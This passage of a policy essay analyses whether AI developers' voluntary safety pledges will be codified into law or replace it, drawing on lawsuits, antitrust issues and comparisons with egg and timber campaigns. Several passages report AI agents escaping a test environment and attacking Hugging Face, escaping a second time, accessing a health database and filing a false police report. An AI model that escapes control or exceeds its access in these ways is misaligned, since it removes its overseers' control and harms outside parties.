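For most of 2026 Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law, so developers' pledges had little federal legislation to displace. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, and Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they stress the need to regulate AI. President Trump can still veto a bill, but a pledge made in 2027 could displace more than the same pledge would have a year earlier, and developers have more reason to offer one.

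#### Outsiders struggle to check compliance

Most of what an AI developer promises happens inside the company, so it is harder for outsiders to check than the size of a cage or a car's exhaust. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 White House commitments. The average was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The scores were based only on what the companies had disclosed, so a low score could mean that a company had done little or that it had published little.

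Developers can miss failures too. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of this days later from Hugging Face. An outside group that reads published frameworks could not have noticed earlier.

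AI developers can allow closer inspection. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement Anthropic announced in October that gives six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools. METR can publish its assessment without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could end it.

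A broken AI promise can stay hidden for a long time until an incident reveals it. By contrast, official figures showed the European car makers' failure every year. Legislators who learn of a failure from an incident are more likely to write a law in a hurry.

#### Restraint costs a developer its lead

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. The table uses made-up numbers to show why this can lead a firm to want a law. It gives one developer's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice.

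| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 6 | 1 |
| Developer races | 9 | 4 |

Each developer's payoff is 3 higher if it races, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both slowed down. A law that penalizes racing by more than 3 makes slowing down the better choice for each developer, so both slow down and get 6. An AI developer can therefore want a binding slowdown before it has spent anything on one, whereas egg producers came to defend a cage-free rule after they had paid for barns.

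Foreign competition could turn both firms against the law. If a developer beyond the law's reach would catch up during the slowdown, slowing together might be worth only 3 to each firm, and both would prefer to race for 4. This probably explains why developers who favour a slowdown want an international one. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In September, Altman asked for federal regulation and for government help with a treaty that would include China.

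A developer's support for a law may also fade faster than an egg producer's, because a company that has paused training can resume it the next day, while a barn without cages stays that way. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for deregulation.

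#### Joint restraint may be illegal

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Six days earlier, Amodei had published the essay calling for a slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this was an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

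The claim looks hard to win, because a favourable reply to an essay falls far short of a binding agreement. But the prospect of years of litigation may be enough to deter companies from making joint promises. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" to allow safety talks between competitors, and Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

The subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption, and American antitrust law generally protects firms that lobby together. Developers therefore take less legal risk by jointly asking for a compulsory slowdown than by agreeing on a voluntary one. Brazil's soy traders ran the same antitrust risk when they jointly refused to buy from certain farmers. A joint promise to accept audits carries much less risk, because audits don't restrict what anyone sells. Antitrust law thus gives developers a much stronger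 reason to seek legislation on pacing than on disclosure.

### Where eggs and timber are a poor guide

People choose their own chatbots, and nobody buys AI on the public's behalf the way grocers buy eggs. Twenty-five grocers decided which eggs most Americans would find in stores, so campaigners could win over the grocers instead of the shoppers. Large business customers and cloud providers could make safety a condition of their contracts with AI developers, but they have not yet acted as the grocers did. The Pentagon used its considerable power as a buyer to demand fewer limits, and the administration punished Anthropic for refusing, much as Brazilian states had punished the soy traders.

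The harm is also less certain. Hens are already kept in cages, while the worst AI risks lie in the future and experts disagree about how likely they are. This difference has narrowed since July. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These harms are real but far smaller than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. Legislators can easily cite them to justify requiring incident reports, but they are a much weaker justification for stopping a model because of something it might do.

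AI changes faster than statutes do. A rule on floor space for hens will still make sense in 20 years, but OpenAI published its SB 53 framework in May 2026 and had released three more models by September. A law that lists particular dangers can soon be out of date, while one that only requires each company to follow its own plan lasts longer but is less demanding. An agency that can update the rules avoids both problems, so a weak law is more likely to stay weak if legislators deny regulators that power.

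Some AI developers were asking for regulation before any campaign forced them to change. There is precedent for an industry seeking regulation, since egg producers asked Congress for a national standard in 2011. Developers' early support changes what campaigners need to achieve. It is fairly easy to get an AI company to say that it supports a law, and the company gives up nothing by saying so while Congress is deadlocked. It is harder to get the company to support a law that would restrict it.

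### Lawsuits that bypass pledges and legislatures

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI models. No developer has promised such a halt, and no legislature has required one. Claims Journal covered the case in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

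The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including building systems that improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

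Much of the evidence comes from the defendants, including Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If courts treat such warnings as admissions, executives may stop giving them, and people campaigning for a law would lose some of their most persuasive material.

The lawsuit is unlikely to bring about a complete halt, because a judge would have to impose on a whole industry a much stricter measure than legislators chose when they considered the question. The suit could still matter if the companies had to hand over internal documents, or if the judge ordered something narrower, such as outside oversight of new models.

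Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. If the filing caused the pause, the attorney general won more restraint in weeks than any boycott has. But OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had escaped a test environment for a second time, which would have been enough reason to pause without the filing.

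Government lawyers can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty without new legislation. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the same Unfair Competition Law. Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. If the states succeed, a company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it could be liable for deceiving its customers. Companies might then keep their promises or make vaguer ones.

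The suits could also make developers more interested in a federal override, because a company that faces separate cases in many states has much to gain from a single national standard, especially one that limits what state courts can do.

### Codification, substitution or a weak federal law

PauseAI makes the argument for codification, and wants to hold Google to its Seoul promises partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". On this view, campaigners can use a company's public promise as a standard, and legislators have a reason to make that standard compulsory whenever the company breaks it. California's legislature followed this reasoning when it passed SB 53, and Amodei's November proposals would apply the same reasoning to outside audits and the pace of development.

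Others expect or fear that company commitments will replace regulation. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lawyer, argues that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" among companies control its safety. Basu summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Johnston's *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that campaigns can easily reward companies for looking better instead of being better. Voters who can't tell the difference might be satisfied with a well-presented framework and see less need for a law.

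Hashim and Nathan Calvin worry most about a weak federal law that would require roughly what the large developers already do and stop the states from requiring more. Both raised this objection to Anthropic's October draft. The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's earlier requests for relief from state rules fit the same pattern.

The likely outcome depends on the promise. The evidence strongly suggests that governments will write promises to publish frameworks and report incidents into law, since California, New York and the EU have already done so and the companies lost little by it. Outside audits are the next most likely to be required by law. Several developers say they accept them, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require some form of them.

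Neither a law nor a reliable pledge to hold back dangerous models looks likely. California and New York left such a requirement out of their statutes, and Anthropic has weakened its own pledge. It is hard to show that the accord took the place of a law that would otherwise have passed, since no bill on the subject was close to passing in Congress when the companies signed it. But this promise is also the most burdensome to keep, so developers would gain the most here from persuading legislators that a voluntary limit is enough.

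The main uncertainty is whether a federal law will override state safety laws. A rough estimate is a one in three chance that Congress enacts a frontier AI safety law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Democrats in Congress want to regulate, and Swenson reports that the president has expressed openness to more guardrails. But the president has also called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and a minority of senators can usually block a bill. If a law passes, there is perhaps a two in three chance that it overrides some state safety laws, because the president and most developers would want that in exchange for their support.

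These figures imply a 22% chance of a federal law that overrides state law, an 11% chance of one that leaves the states free to go further, and a 67% chance of no federal law. Without a federal law, the states would probably keep adding their own. A disaster could make all these numbers wrong, most likely by making a strict law possible.

#### Signs that would tell them apart

Several events in 2027 and 2028 should show which way things are going.

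- **The next version of the FRONTIER Act.** The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027. A new version that let states set stricter rules would point to codification. One that kept the override but dropped licensed evaluators would point to a weak federal law.
- **Anthropic's revised draft.** Its clause on state laws will show whether the company means to lobby for the federal floor that Amodei proposed.
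- **The reasons officials give for inaction.** If a committee drops a bill that had the votes and its chair cites the accord, that would be the best evidence yet of substitution in AI. A refusal to act on a bill with little support would say almost nothing.
- **Enforcement of SB 53.** Anyone can check whether OpenAI published its risk tiers. If California ignores even a clear and well-documented breach, the law will add little to a voluntary promise.
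- **New York's office for frontier AI.** If it tightens the rules after January 2027 and developers respond by asking Congress for an override more urgently, the weak federal outcome becomes more likely.
- **Political money.** Developers who sincerely want binding rules should stop paying for campaigns against candidates who propose them.

### What campaigners can build into a demand

Campaigners can ask a company to call publicly for a law as part of its pledge. The company would name a bill, or describe the duty it wants every large developer to have, and promise not to seek an override of stricter state laws. It would then be telling voters that its own promise is not enough, which could offset the fall in support that pledges caused in the survey experiments. None of those experiments tested a pledge that included a call for a law, so this is only a plausible guess. The demand should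 also cover trade associations and political funds the company pays for. Otherwise, the company could endorse a bill in public while those groups lobby against it on the company's behalf.

PauseAI's three demands to Google show how to make a pledge easy to check. Anyone can see whether a safety report appeared by a set date and whether it names the outside testers. Legislators could copy such terms into a statute with few changes. A demand that a company "take safety seriously" would give them no specific terms to copy and would encourage the cosmetic changes that Johnston warns about.

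In California, campaigners can make a developer's promise partly enforceable without a new law by persuading the developer to write it into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The developer could later weaken the framework, so campaigners should also ask for several months' notice of any change. Anthropic's decision to keep its main policy separate from its SB 53 document suggests that companies will resist adding promises to the framework, and their resistance would help show which promises they expect to break.

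A pledge can also include a consequence for failure. Swiss respondents liked voluntary schemes better when failure triggered new legislation. A developer can't bind a legislature, but it can promise to support a specified bill within a month of missing a deadline or abandoning a safeguard. After a breach, campaigners could then ask the developer to support that bill, not just to make another promise.

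Campaigners should match their demands to the pressure they can apply. A consumer boycott can win a published timetable or a narrower contract, but it can't by itself make a leading developer stop training while its rivals continue. Campaigners who want a halt may do better by enlisting the company's own researchers, who are expensive to replace and whose objections seem to have helped change the Pentagon deal.

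They should also put demands for restraint to each company separately. A developer that promises to slow down only if named competitors do the same exposes itself to the kind of claim the subscribers have made. Promising to support a law that would slow everyone carries much less legal risk.
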